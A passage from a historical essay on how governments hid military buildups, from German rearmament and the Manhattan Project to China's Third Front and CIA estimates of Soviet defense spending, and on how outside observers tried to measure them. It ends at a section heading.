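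The treaty banned tanks, so Krupp developed and built them under the name of tractors. The army's weapons office asked for a light tank in 1930, and Krupp developed one that it called the "small tractor". The first production contract, for 135 vehicles in 1933, used the code name "agricultural tractor", according to Tank Encyclopedia's *German Reich (1934-1936)*. The first fifteen arrived without turrets and were used only for training, according to the American Heritage Museum's *Sd.Kfz.101 Panzerkampfwagen Ausf.A*. A turretless hull on tracks might pass for a tractor at a distance, but the finished vehicle, with its turret and two machine guns, could not. The cover therefore worked better in documents than it did for the tank itself. By October 1935 the army was displaying the same model to a harvest festival crowd, as a photograph in German History in Documents and Images' *Tank Demonstration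 at a Harvest Festival in Brückeberg (October 1, 1935)* shows.

The Heinkel He 111 had better cover because Lufthansa actually flew it as an airliner. It carried ten passengers and had a smoking lounge where the designers meant to put a bomb bay. The military version went into mass production soon after March 1935.

Foreign observers knew that Germany was designing airliners with bombing in mind, and many of them overstated the threat. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966), a thesis based on published diplomatic documents, parliamentary debates and newspapers, collects their counts of "convertible" aircraft. In early 1934 the British Air Ministry thought that about 250 German commercial planes could serve in a war, roughly a fifth of those with licenses. Captain Guest, a member of Parliament, put the number at 1,099 in March and 1,800 in July.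 Lord Rothermere's newspapers put it at about 2,400, a third more than all the licensed aircraft that the Air Ministry believed Germany had. Interest in convertible aircraft had faded by early 1935, as bombers and fighters came to resemble civilian planes less.

Estimates of the army's size ran into the same difficulty, because observers differed on whom to count as a soldier. The French put the army at 140,000 men in October 1933 and about 165,000 in December, against a limit of 100,000. They also counted about 100,000 police who trained as soldiers for two months each summer, and about a million members of Nazi and nationalist organizations, some of whom trained for several months and others for one evening a week.

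### The estimates before March 1935

The British Air Ministry counted Germany's existing aircraft fairly accurately but was much worse at judging how quickly Germany would build more.

The table lists the main figures Purves reports, including those from after the announcement. In British usage, "first-line" aircraft were those organized into squadrons at operational airfields and backed by large reserves. Trainers and spare aircraft did not count.

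| Date | Who gave the figure | German air strength |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1933 | British Air Ministry | At least 127 aircraft suitable for military use |
| February 1934 | British Air Ministry | 338 military aircraft, including 62 under construction |
| November 1934 | British government | 600 to 1,000 military aircraft |
| November 1934 | French government | 1,100 military aircraft |
| Spring 1935 | German officials | 800 to 850 first-line aircraft |
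| Spring 1935 | British Air Ministry | About 1,375 military aircraft |
| June 1936 | *The Observer* | 3,000 first-line aircraft by the end of the year |
| Autumn 1936 | British Air Ministry | 1,100 first-line aircraft |

Purves thinks that even the Air Ministry's figures for November 1934 were slightly high. When Germany had formed the first 22 of its 48 planned squadrons, it had 565 aircraft suitable for them, many of which lacked engines or other parts.

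The British Air Ministry underestimated how quickly Germany would increase aircraft production. In February 1934 it put German output at 60 aircraft a month. The factories averaged 31 a month in 1933, 164 in 1934 and 265 in 1935. Fewer than half of the aircraft built in 1934 were military types, and the ministry's figure may have been fair at the time, but it expected slow growth. In June 1934 it forecast 480 first-line aircraft by the autumn of 1935 and 1,440 by 1942. A few months later it revised this to 1,300 by the autumn of 1936. Sir Edward Ellington, the head of the air force, believed that Germany could quickly build up to 2,000, but the Cabinet never received his opinion because others considered it "unduly alarming".

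The French General Staff, by contrast, overestimated German capacity. It believed that German factories on a war footing could soon produce 2,500 aircraft a month, a figure that Purves traces to the much simpler aircraft of the First World War. Germany had only just reached 700 a month when war broke out in 1939.

On November 28, 1934, Stanley Baldwin, the senior minister who spoke for the government on air defense, told the House of Commons that German air strength was less than half of Britain's strength in Europe. He took the Air Ministry's count of 1,000 German military aircraft and subtracted reserves in the same proportion as Britain's, which left about 250 for the front line against at least 560 in Britain. He added that Britain would still be 50 percent stronger a year later, apparently ignoring the Air Ministry's revised forecast.

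The Foreign Office had doubted the British Air Ministry since at least June. Sir Robert Vansittart, the Foreign Office's permanent head, had a source inside the German Air Ministry who gave him the German air budget and details of construction. He and a colleague passed what they knew to Winston Churchill, then out of office, and the colleague also briefed journalists. Much of the public alarm that embarrassed the government therefore began with its own officials.

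### The claim of parity

Hermann Göring revealed the air force on March 9, 1935, and Hitler reintroduced conscription a week later. Hitler then told the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, that Germany had reached parity with Britain in the air. Simon repeated this claim to the Commons on April 3 (Hansard 1935). It caused an uproar because Baldwin had promised the opposite four months before.

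German officials explained that Hitler meant 800 to 850 first-line aircraft, as many as Britain had in its squadrons at home, abroad and with the fleet. The Air Ministry didn't believe it. Lord Londonderry, the air minister, told the House of Lords that Germany could reach that number only if it counted aircraft it needed as reserves. He was right. Germany had 1,888 aircraft of all kinds in March 1935, but a very high proportion were trainers, and Purves puts Germany's organized military strength at roughly half of Britain's.

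The Foreign Office generally accepted the claim. Simon wrote to the prime minister on April 10 that he could see "no likely motive" for German officials to exaggerate. After years of catching Germany hiding weapons, British diplomats seem to have found it hard to imagine that it would pretend to have more than it did. Yet Hitler had an obvious motive to exaggerate, because Germany had just repudiated a treaty while its air force was still full of trainers, and it was safer if its neighbors thought it too strong to punish.

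The air force staged displays to support the claim. It repainted Ju 52 transports to look like new bombers and flew them in large formations, alongside modern fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. The Do 17 bomber outpaced foreign fighters at air shows, but its makers had built that example by hand, and the production model had smaller engines and was considerably slower. Officials also let the American aviator Charles Lindbergh tour factories and fly German aircraft. He concluded that resisting Germany would be foolhardy and told Allied officials so. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, took that assessment with him to the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain and France agreed to let Germany have part of Czechoslovakia.

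Hitler's exaggerated boast also made it much easier for the British government to ask Parliament for money to expand the air force, which it had already been planning to do. In May 1935 the government said it would raise the home air force from 580 first-line aircraft to about 1,500 by March 1937, TIME's *Great Britain* (1935) reported.

### Why the estimates went from too low to too high

Britain's low and high figures for German air strength came mostly from different sources. According to the news report *British Decision*, Baldwin told the Commons that May that he still had no reason to doubt his figure for current strength, but had been "completely wrong" about the future. His forecast had been too low. The later figures that were far too high came mostly from newspapers and politicians, while the Air Ministry stayed skeptical. Purves concludes that the government's estimates were usually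 closer to the truth than those in the press, but he was writing before most of the official papers for these years were open and had to rely partly on ministers' memoirs.

Baldwin's failed forecast did much of the damage because it discredited the people who were counting correctly. Churchill said on May 2, 1935, that German ascendancy in the air was "already a fact", in a speech reproduced on the International Churchill Society's website. He was wrong about that month but right about the trend, and the Air Ministry now had to admit that Germany's aircraft industry was better organized for war than Britain's. Politicians were still arguing over the blame a year later. Londonderry, by then out of office, insisted that Baldwin had known the rate of German rearmament all along, according to *German Arms*. Baldwin replied that Germany had sped up after his advisers made their estimates, The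 Press reported in *German Aerial Expansion* (1936).

The critics also counted different things from the Air Ministry. They estimated how large an air force Germany could have from its factories, workers, airfields and flying clubs, while the Ministry looked for squadrons. Both approaches were reasonable, but newspapers often reported the air force Germany could have as the one it already had. Brigadier-General Groves, a well-known writer on air power, compared Londonderry's 1934 figure of 1,000 military aircraft with the government's later estimate of about 1,200 first-line aircraft, and asked how Germany could have added only 200 in two years. His own figure was 2,500.

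As Germany tightened military security and treated informers more brutally in 1936 and 1937, reporters lost the sources who could have told them about squadrons. They could still see that the aircraft industry was enormous, so they inferred the size of the air force from that. Most British readers already believed that bombers could destroy whole cities and that no defense would stop them, so a high figure was easier to believe than a low one and seemed more prudent.

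The Air Ministry's later record was also imperfect. It rightly rejected Göring's boast in May 1935 that Germany would have 2,000 first-line aircraft by the end of the year. But it guessed that Germany wanted only as many aircraft as France, about 1,500 by 1937. By the autumn of 1936 it was warning of at least 4,000. Its estimate of 1,100 for that autumn matched a confidential statement from the German government, but that government had by then misled Britain by both overstating and understating its air strength.

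### When secrecy stopped being necessary

Since 1933, Germany had been testing how much it needed to hide. That June, a German Air Ministry official told the British air attaché that trying to keep air rearmament secret was useless. He took this back after Britain protested, but the attaché remained convinced that the German government had arranged the conversation to see how Britain would react. In October, Germany walked out of the Disarmament Conference and announced that it would leave the League of Nations, and no government responded with force.

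Purves writes that by March 1935 Hitler had decided that Britain, France and Italy would not intervene effectively if he announced rearmament openly. German History in Documents and Images gives a slightly different reason for the announcement, the regime's growing strength at home and abroad. Military strength alone cannot explain the timing, since the German air force was still much weaker than Britain's. The expectation that nobody would act seems to have mattered more. Hitler also gave up very little secrecy, because other governments already knew most of the secret and the British government had published a paper criticizing German rearmament just before the announcement.

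Germany continued to hide military preparations where other countries might still have intervened. In June 1935, three months after the announcement, German planners discussed the Rhineland, the border region that the treaty had closed to German troops. Hitler had assured France that he was taking no military action there. The planners allowed only the most urgent preparations and ordered the strictest secrecy about them, to avoid trouble abroad. German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936.

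The government stopped issuing Mefo bills in April 1938, when, according to the Nuremberg prosecutors, it no longer saw any need to hide the extent of rearmament. It still kept the air force's real numbers secret, because an accurate count would have exposed the exaggeration. *The German Air Force* (1939), an article in an aviation engineering journal, reported that sending such information abroad was still high treason in 1939. Another article in the same issue, *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* (1939), described the estimates then in circulation as ranging from the extremely cautious to the "fantastic and even ridiculous".

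## Secret, dispersed and underground industry, 1940–1980

Once the Second World War began, no major power could hide that it was arming. Governments still put factories out of sight, both to keep a few new weapons secret and to protect the plants that made ordinary ones from bombing. An aircraft factory deep inside a mountain is safe from most bombs even if the enemy knows where it is, while a wooden laboratory in the desert depends on the enemy not knowing what happens there. The United States relied on secrecy for its atomic bomb project. Germany after 1943 and China after 1964 moved industry mainly to protect it, and any secrecy was partly a by-product.

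### Paying for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and designed the bombs at a much smaller laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Oak Ridge and Hanford were far too big to hide from people living nearby, who could see that the government was spending heavily on something. The project depended on hiding its purpose from them and its scale from people who saw only the national accounts.

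To keep the atomic bomb secret from Germany, the American government also kept it secret from Congress. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, advised President Roosevelt to ask for a further $315 million to spend at the president's discretion. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush also feared that no committee would believe in the bomb.

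The War Department funded the Manhattan Project from large, dull accounts. Two of them were the Army Corps of Engineers' appropriations and a fund called "Expediting Production", according to a memo to the secretary of war from his deputy, Patterson (1945). In 1944 Congress authorized $800 million through an innocuous clause that only eight legislators understood, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had told some other legislators in closed sessions that a secret project existed.

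By February 1945 this arrangement was becoming harder to maintain. The project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste and expensive housing. The department had already refused to let a Senate committee visit Hanford, and a congressman named Engel was threatening to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough but truthful breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which would not reveal that the project was building a bomb.

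Construction accounted for most of the Manhattan Project's cost. A table on Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy, lists 73 percent of the spending as plant and the rest as operations. The emphasis on construction probably helped hide the project, since the government was building factories all over the country. The project cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's first estimate of $400 million. The overrun is a poor measure of what secrecy cost, because nobody had built plants like these before. Secrecy can still lead to losses when it keeps auditors away, as it did at Captain Lohmann's companies.

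### Workers and electricity

The Manhattan Project's needs were enormous for a single program but small relative to the American economy. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives figures for money and workers, and *Kilowatts to Kilotons* (Reed) gives figures for electricity at Oak Ridge.

| Resource | Manhattan Project | National total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
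| Money, whole war | About $2 billion | About $300 billion | 0.7% |
| Workers, at the peak in June 1944 | 125,310 | About 55 million | 0.2% |
| Electricity, August 1945 (Oak Ridge only) | 200 million kWh | 22,700 million kWh | 0.9% |

A foreign analyst with perfect American statistics would have struggled to notice shares this small while every other arms program was growing too. The electricity share is much lower than the most often repeated figure, which is that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of all the power generated in the United States. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the district, gave that figure in his memoirs. Reed thinks Nichols had in mind the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility. Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 megawatts, about 12 percent of the utility's capacity of 2,507 megawatts. An analyst with that utility's accounts would therefore have had a large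 customer to explain, although other war industries also used a great deal of power.

Secrecy made the sites harder to staff. Recruiters had to compete with better-publicized war programs during a labor shortage, according to the Manhattan District's official history, and they could not tell applicants what the work was for. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that secrecy required remote sites, where living conditions were often poor. Construction workers at Hanford left at an average rate of 20 percent a month, and three resigned for every one the contractors dismissed. Many who resigned gave reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as illness. Wellerstein estimates that the project had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945, nearly four times its peak workforce. The project could tolerate this turnover because most of the workers who left had never learned what they were making.

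### How the Soviet Union found out

Soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported that Britain and the United States were working on a fission weapon, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. The Oak Ridge and Hanford plants had not yet been built, so no one could have photographed them.

The secrecy itself provided a second clue. In 1940 American physicists began, on their own initiative, to withhold papers on nuclear fission. One unpublished result showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor's chain reaction can continue. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and tried to use a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Withholding papers therefore hurt the German program, but their absence was noticeable.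 In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, looked through foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Since Soviet spies had already reported this, Flerov's deduction probably mattered less than its fame suggests.

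The most valuable information came from Los Alamos, which employed a couple of thousand people at most. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identifies four Soviet sources there: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer. They could report things that the tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know.

American counterintelligence had worked hard to prevent this. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, and agents handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, and some cases were not leaks at all. Several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the energy in uranium-235, which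 they had read about in a Bible college pamphlet.

The FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, as a Soviet spy, according to Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. But the FBI did not hear of Seborer's spying until the mid-1950s, after he had moved to Moscow, and the public learned of it only decades later. Before 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, so the current list may be incomplete.

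### Germany's dispersed aircraft factories

The Allies knew where most of Germany's large aircraft factories were and had begun to bomb them. From 1943 the German government broke up the big plants and moved the work to many smaller ones, which made parts and sent them to assembly points. Dispersal protects production because a single raid can destroy only a small part of it and the remaining targets are harder to find.

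The main assessment is the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), which American investigators based on factory visits, interrogations, and records they found in caves, cellars and attics. They estimated that bombing reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. About half of this loss came from the destruction of airframe plants. The other half came from dispersal, because of the move itself, management spread more thinly, and inefficient work at the new sites. Germany reported building 53,000 aircraft in the same period. On these figures, it could have built 71,000 without the bombing, and dispersal reduced that total by about 9,000, or one in eight.

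The investigators nevertheless thought that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had left the factories where they were. This is a guess, and one of their own findings weakens it a little. Bombs were bad at destroying machine tools, and workers could often dig heavy equipment out of the rubble and restart it fairly quickly.

Germany could absorb the cost because its factories had spare capacity. Most had worked a single shift before 1944, so the industry had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed. A report by BIOS, a British body that studied German industry after the war, found that an aircraft firm with its main factory at Manzell had occupied about eleven factories before the bombing of early 1944, and that they generally worked only day shifts. Output rose steeply in the spring of 1944, despite the heaviest raids, because managers had prepared the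 increase six to nine months earlier.

Dispersal also made the industry dependent on transport, because a fuselage from one town and an engine from another had to reach the same assembly hall. By late 1944 the small factories were still hard to hit, but Allied attacks on railways and fuel had made it increasingly difficult to deliver what they made.

### What the Allies could no longer count

Allied intelligence on the German aircraft industry was reasonably good through 1943 but worsened after the factories dispersed. Analysts lost track of many important sites, misread aerial photographs and relied on bad sources. They expected Germany to produce 22,440 aircraft in 1944, which was 44 percent below the 39,807 deliveries in German records.

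But the German records may be unreliable. Combined Bomber Offensive (2015), a history blog, reproduces a passage from the Survey about roughly 17,000 aircraft that investigators could not account for when they compared reported deliveries with known losses. The investigators thought the production ministry might have rigged its figures to please Hitler, who demanded miracles from his officials. If so, some of the aircraft never existed, although a gap like this usually points to hidden goods. Subtracting all 17,000 from the reported total of 39,000 leaves 22,000, which is almost exactly the Allied estimate. That match probably makes the estimate look more accurate than it was, since a collapsing air force would also have kept incomplete records of its losses.

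Hitler and Göring had accurate information on American plans for aircraft production but dismissed the figures as impossible.

### Moving underground

Dispersing production became so inefficient that German planners wanted to concentrate it again. They could not do this safely above ground, so they turned to mines and tunnels. In early 1944, the firm at Manzell began an underground factory with a planned floor area of about 40,000 square meters. The firm intended to employ some 9,000 people in its part of the site over three shifts.

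The Survey concluded that Germany decided to move industry underground too late to help its war production, while the digging used up millions of hours of labor. It counted those hours as a benefit of the bombing. The fear of attack can therefore weaken a country's war effort by leading it to divert labor to excavation.

Concentration camp prisoners supplied much of the labor at Mittelwerk, the underground factory near Nordhausen that assembled V-2 rockets. The German government moved rocket production there, into tunnels that had served as a fuel depot, after British bombers struck the research station at Peenemünde in August 1943. Prisoners from the Dora camp enlarged the tunnels and, in the first months, also slept in them amid the dust and noise of the blasting. About 60,000 people passed through Dora and its subcamps, and roughly a third of them died.

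The rock above Mittelwerk protected it from bombs, but the factory still needed a railway to bring in parts and take out rockets. Like the smaller plants above ground, it depended on a transport system that the Allies could see and attack.

### China's Third Front

In 1964 Mao Zedong's government began a huge construction program in China's remote southwest and west, a region far from the coast and the Soviet border that it called the Third Front. Unlike Germany, which had moved existing factories while they were being bombed, China built new ones for a war that never came. Naughton (1988), in *The Third Front*, describes the aim as a self-sufficient industrial base that could serve as a strategic reserve if China were drawn into war. He dates the main effort to 1964–1971, and work continued until about 1980.

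Planners told builders to put plants near mountains, disperse them and hide them. Mountain sites and dispersal were mainly protection against air attack. Hiding the plants served both protection and secrecy, since camouflage can mislead a bomber crew as well as a photo analyst. The government also kept the whole program top secret, which was a more ambitious form of concealment because it covered an industrial region and not just individual sites.

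According to Chinese figures, the Third Front took roughly two-fifths of state capital investment between the mid-1960s and 1980. By comparison, the Manhattan Project took less than 1 percent of American war spending. The Third Front was too large to hide among other budget items, so its secrecy depended on the government's control of the press, statistics and travel.

The siting rule was expensive. A factory in a side valley needed its own road, power line, water supply and housing. Where builders spread a factory's workshops over several valleys, trucks had to carry parts between buildings that would have stood side by side in an ordinary plant. The railways connecting the region to the rest of China ran through difficult mountains, and the government used masses of laborers to make up for its lack of machinery. Plants stood idle or worked below capacity if they were ready before their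 railway or suppliers. Naughton found that by the 1980s Chinese articles were discussing huge costs and a legacy of problems, though only indirectly and through anecdotes.

How wasteful China's secret industrial reserve was depends partly on how likely war seemed in 1964. Like insurance, a reserve can be worth having even if it is never used, and Chinese leaders had reason to worry about both the United States and the Soviet Union. The secrecy is harder to defend on these grounds, because a reserve that an attacker does not know about cannot discourage an attack and can help only after a war has started.

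The Third Front is no longer secret. Naughton (2024) writes in *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years* that talk of it is ubiquitous in China.

### The plutonium plant at Fuling

Project 816, an underground plant near Fuling in what is now the municipality of Chongqing, is the most extreme example of the Third Front's approach. Its reactor would have made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and a plant beside it would have separated it from the used fuel. The government approved the plant in 1966, began construction in 1967 and canceled it, unfinished, in 1984, according to Zhang's *Project 816* (2010). The site had mountains for protection, solid granite for tunneling and a river for water, as iChongqing's *One Mysterious Nuclear Military Plant in Chongqing, Hidden for Half Century* explains.

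Some 60,000 soldiers dug the Fuling plant, and at least 70 people died, Smithsonian Magazine reports. They left more than 130 roads, tunnels and passages totaling 21 kilometers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction*. After seventeen years the site had produced no plutonium. China made its weapons material elsewhere, at Jiuquan and at a second Third Front plant near Guangyuan. The Federation of American Scientists dates the start of production at Guangyuan to mid-1973, when Fuling still had eleven years of construction ahead. Tunneling cannot explain all of the difference, because by 1984 the government had also come to care more about economic growth than about preparing for war.

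The plant stayed secret for longer than it took to build. It had only a code name, and The World of Chinese quotes a local resident who knew nothing about it. Until China opened it to tourists in April 2010, published lists of Chinese plutonium plants included only Jiuquan and Guangyuan. The Open Source Center, an American government office that monitors foreign media, then translated Chinese television reports about the site. American intelligence agencies may have known about it earlier, since they do not publish everything they find.

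### What a mountain does not hide

Digging leaves visible traces, starting with the excavated rock. If Fuling's 21 kilometers of passages averaged 5 meters wide and 5 meters high, the soldiers removed about 525,000 cubic meters, not counting the much larger reactor hall. Broken rock takes up about 50 percent more space than solid rock, so the heap would be nearly 800,000 cubic meters. Spread 5 meters deep, it would cover about 16 hectares, or more than twenty soccer fields. Builders can tip some of it into a river or use it for roads, but that work is visible too. A workforce of 60,000 also needs barracks and a steady supply of food, and the finished plant needs power lines and a road wide enough for heavy equipment.

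A satellite can photograph all of this, as well as the tunnel entrances and road at Fordow, Iran's later enrichment plant, which is also inside a mountain. But a mine, a hydroelectric project or an army depot would produce similar heaps and roads. History News Network's *A Chinese Nuclear Site, Hidden in a Mountain, Is Reborn* describes a single chimney that still stands on the mountaintop at Fuling. The chimney was visible for decades before the public learned what it was for.

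American analysts had more success with the site of China's first nuclear test, which stood in open desert at Lop Nur. In August 1964 they concluded from satellite photographs that it was a nuclear test site and would be ready in about two months. But they doubted that China would test a bomb before the end of the year, because they thought it did not yet have enough nuclear material. China exploded one there on October 16. The analysts had misjudged what was happening inside the plants that made the material.

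Running a plant reveals more than building it does. An underground reactor, like an underground data center, has to release all its heat outside. The Federation of American Scientists lists the reactor at Guangyuan at 1,000 megawatts. A reactor that released that much heat into 20 cubic meters of river water per second would warm the water by about 12 degrees Celsius, which an infrared camera could detect from the air. Separating plutonium from used fuel also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that sensitive instruments can detect far downwind. Fuling's reactor never ran, so the plant produced neither sign, which may partly explain why it stayed secret for so long.

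## Soviet military spending and foreign attempts to measure it, 1950s–1991

The Soviet Union hid what its military cost, though it paraded its missiles through Moscow and no foreign government doubted that its army was huge. Foreign governments wanted to know the cost because the military's share of national output might show how long Soviet leaders could sustain the buildup, and whether a weak economy would push them toward arms control.

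### One line in the budget

Each year the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, adopted a state budget with a single figure for defense. In the 1970s and early 1980s the figure was between 17 and 18 billion rubles. The economic historian Mark Harrison calculates in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003) that this was 2.8 percent of gross national product in 1980. An article from the Hoover Institution points out that Soviet shoppers spent more than the official defense figure on sugar and sweets in government stores. The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the National Security Council, calls the figure "patently false".

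The official Soviet defense budget was a real figure, but it covered only part of military spending. Soviet officials admitted in 1987 that it paid for the upkeep of the troops, military construction and pensions. Weapons purchases and military research were listed under development of the national economy, along with subsidies and investment for civilian industry. Harrison takes this from a 1999 account by Yuri Masliukov, a former head of the state planning agency, and Evgeny Glubokov, who had worked with him on the defense industry. By their figures, weapons cost about 35 billion rubles in 1989 and research about 14 billion, together nearly two-thirds of the full military budget. The Soviet Union thus put ordinary military costs in the civilian budget, while Germany had padded its open military budget to pay for banned work.

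Low official prices also hid part of Soviet military spending. The Defense Ministry bought weapons below cost, and the state covered the factories' losses elsewhere. Economists called the ministry's money "heavy rubles" because each one bought so much. At official prices, weapons purchases in 1988 came to 34.2 billion rubles. Dmitri Steinberg, an economist who interviewed Soviet statisticians and defense managers, found another 20.4 billion in direct subsidies to the arms industry, 20.5 billion in subsidies from its suppliers, and 3.8 billion in weapons costs shifted onto civilian products made by the same industry. These bring the total to 78.9 billion, about 2.3 times what the ministry paid.

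The Soviet government understated its military budget for diplomatic reasons. Between 1973 and 1987 it repeatedly proposed that both sides cut military spending, and a low, slightly falling published budget made the offers look sincere. Stalin's government had falsified its military budget for the same reason during the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, and returned to fairly truthful figures in 1936. Masliukov and Glubokov date the later deception from 1963, but Harrison thinks it began before 1960. Masliukov and Glubokov's own figure for 1960 is 15.3 billion rubles, while the published figure was 9.3 billion.

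### The building-block method

The CIA ignored the published figure and estimated what the forces it could observe would cost. Its *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities* describes this "building-block" method as it stood in December 1976.

Analysts first listed the missiles, aircraft and ships the Soviet military bought each year, the people it employed, and the bases it built. The quality of their evidence varied widely. For construction, they had data on about 95 percent of missile sites, airfields and nuclear storage sites, but on only 5 to 10 percent of naval facilities and at most 5 percent of ground force facilities.

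They then estimated in dollars what an American manufacturer would charge to build each Soviet design. For a few well-understood weapons, they made detailed engineering studies. More often, they used formulas based on the cost of American weapons and adjusted them to "Sovietize" the estimates. They gave some cheaper items the price of the nearest American equivalent, and they valued soldiers at American pay rates. A computer program, the Strategic Cost Analysis Model (SCAM), multiplied quantities by prices and added up the results.

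To convert their dollar estimates into rubles, analysts compared them with whatever Soviet prices they had and calculated a ruble-dollar ratio for each kind of equipment. They had the best prices for ships, because they could use a published Soviet costing model for merchant vessels. For missiles they had a small sample and extrapolated from the electronics industry. The ratios could differ widely. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) priced Moscow's missile defenses at 100 million rubles or $165 million, and interceptor aircraft at 300 million rubles or $720 million, which is $1.65 per ruble for missile defenses and $2.40 for interceptors.

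Analysts could not use this method for research, because nobody could count it from outside. They estimated it instead from published Soviet spending on science. Research made up about a fifth of the ruble total, but they considered the estimate their least reliable figure.

Analysts used the dollar total to compare Soviet forces with American ones, and the ruble total to judge the burden on the Soviet economy. A hypothetical country shows how differently the two totals can change. It has a GNP of 10 billion rubles. Each year it buys 500 tanks, which would cost $2 million each in the United States, and keeps 100,000 soldiers, who would cost $20,000 each at American pay but receive 1,000 rubles. Analysts at first believe that a dollar's worth of tank costs half a ruble there, and later learn that it costs a full ruble.

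| | Cost in dollars | Cost in rubles, first estimate | Cost in rubles, after new price data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tanks | 1,000 million | 500 million | 1,000 million |
| 100,000 soldiers | 2,000 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Total | 3,000 million | 600 million | 1,100 million |
| Share of GNP | | 6% | 11% |

The estimated burden nearly doubles, although the country has not bought a single extra tank and the dollar total has not changed.

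### The revision of 1976

In May 1976, the CIA raised its estimates of Soviet military spending, according to James Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a history of the agency's work. The estimate for 1970 rose from 29 billion rubles to between 40 and 50 billion, and the estimate for 1975 rose from 34 billion to between 55 and 60 billion, all in 1970 prices. The estimated share of GNP rose from less than 8 percent to between 11 and 13 percent, depending on how broadly one defined defense.

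About 90 percent of the increase in the CIA's estimate came from what the agency called changes in its understanding of ruble prices and costs, and the rest came from larger programs. The agency did not change its view of the size or strength of Soviet forces. The revision could be seen as alarming because Soviet leaders were evidently willing to give up more for their military than the CIA had thought. It also meant that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than previously estimated, since they used far more resources to make the same weapons.

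The reason for the revision is still disputed. Critics believed that a figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, which had reached Western intelligence, had forced the CIA to revise its estimate. The CIA replied that its review of prices would have led to the same result. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, then head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), had already told a congressional committee that the Soviet Union had consistently spent 15 percent of GNP and that earlier estimates were wrong. Hansard (1976) records that Britain had also revised its estimate, to 11 or 12 percent. The British revision is weak support for the CIA if both governments used the same price data.

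The revision considerably reduced the Pentagon's and Congress's trust in the CIA. According to Noren, this happened just as better technical collection had greatly improved the agency's estimates of the weapons themselves.

### Too low or too high

William T. Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde thought the CIA's estimates were too low. They argued that the agency's list of building blocks was bound to be incomplete, and that it attributed too much of the rise in weapons prices to inflation rather than to better weapons. Both suggested that the agency had helped spread Soviet disinformation.

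Lee used Soviet economic statistics to find the machinery industry's total output, subtracted what seemed to go to civilian users, and attributed the rest to the military. This is material accounting applied to a whole economy, and it has the same weakness, because a small error in a large total becomes a large error in the remainder. If estimated output is 100 billion rubles and civilians take 75 billion, the military gets 25 billion. If output was really 104 billion, the military share is 29 billion, so a 4 percent error has become a 16 percent error. The idea was sound enough to worry Soviet officials. Harrison cites a 1937 archival document showing they knew that published industrial figures could reveal weapons purchases in this way.

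Critics on the other side included the economist Franklyn Holzman, who objected to the dollar comparisons. The CIA estimated that Soviet forces in 1983 would have cost $235 billion, against American spending of $204 billion. The Soviet Union used many soldiers because it paid them so little. Soviet officials put a conscript's pay at about $12 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Announce 8% Cut in Military Spending*. Pricing those conscripts at American wages makes the Soviet effort look larger than it would in rubles. Holzman's objection applies much less to the ruble estimates of the military burden, which used Soviet prices where the CIA had them.

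The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also produced an estimate well below the CIA's. A study it published in 1987 put real spending at five to seven times the official figure, but possibly still far below that of the United States and its allies, Lars Foyen reported for Reuters in *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*.

Harrison compares the estimates for 1980:

| Source | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
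|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget on the basis adopted in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Lee | 93 to 106 | 15.0 to 17.1% |
| DIA | 96 to 107 | 15.5 to 17.3% |

Lee had accused the CIA of gross underestimates for years, but the range he arrived at began just below the CIA's figure. By then they disagreed mainly about methods and about whether the Soviet arsenal was growing faster than the CIA believed.

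### The figure Moscow published in 1989

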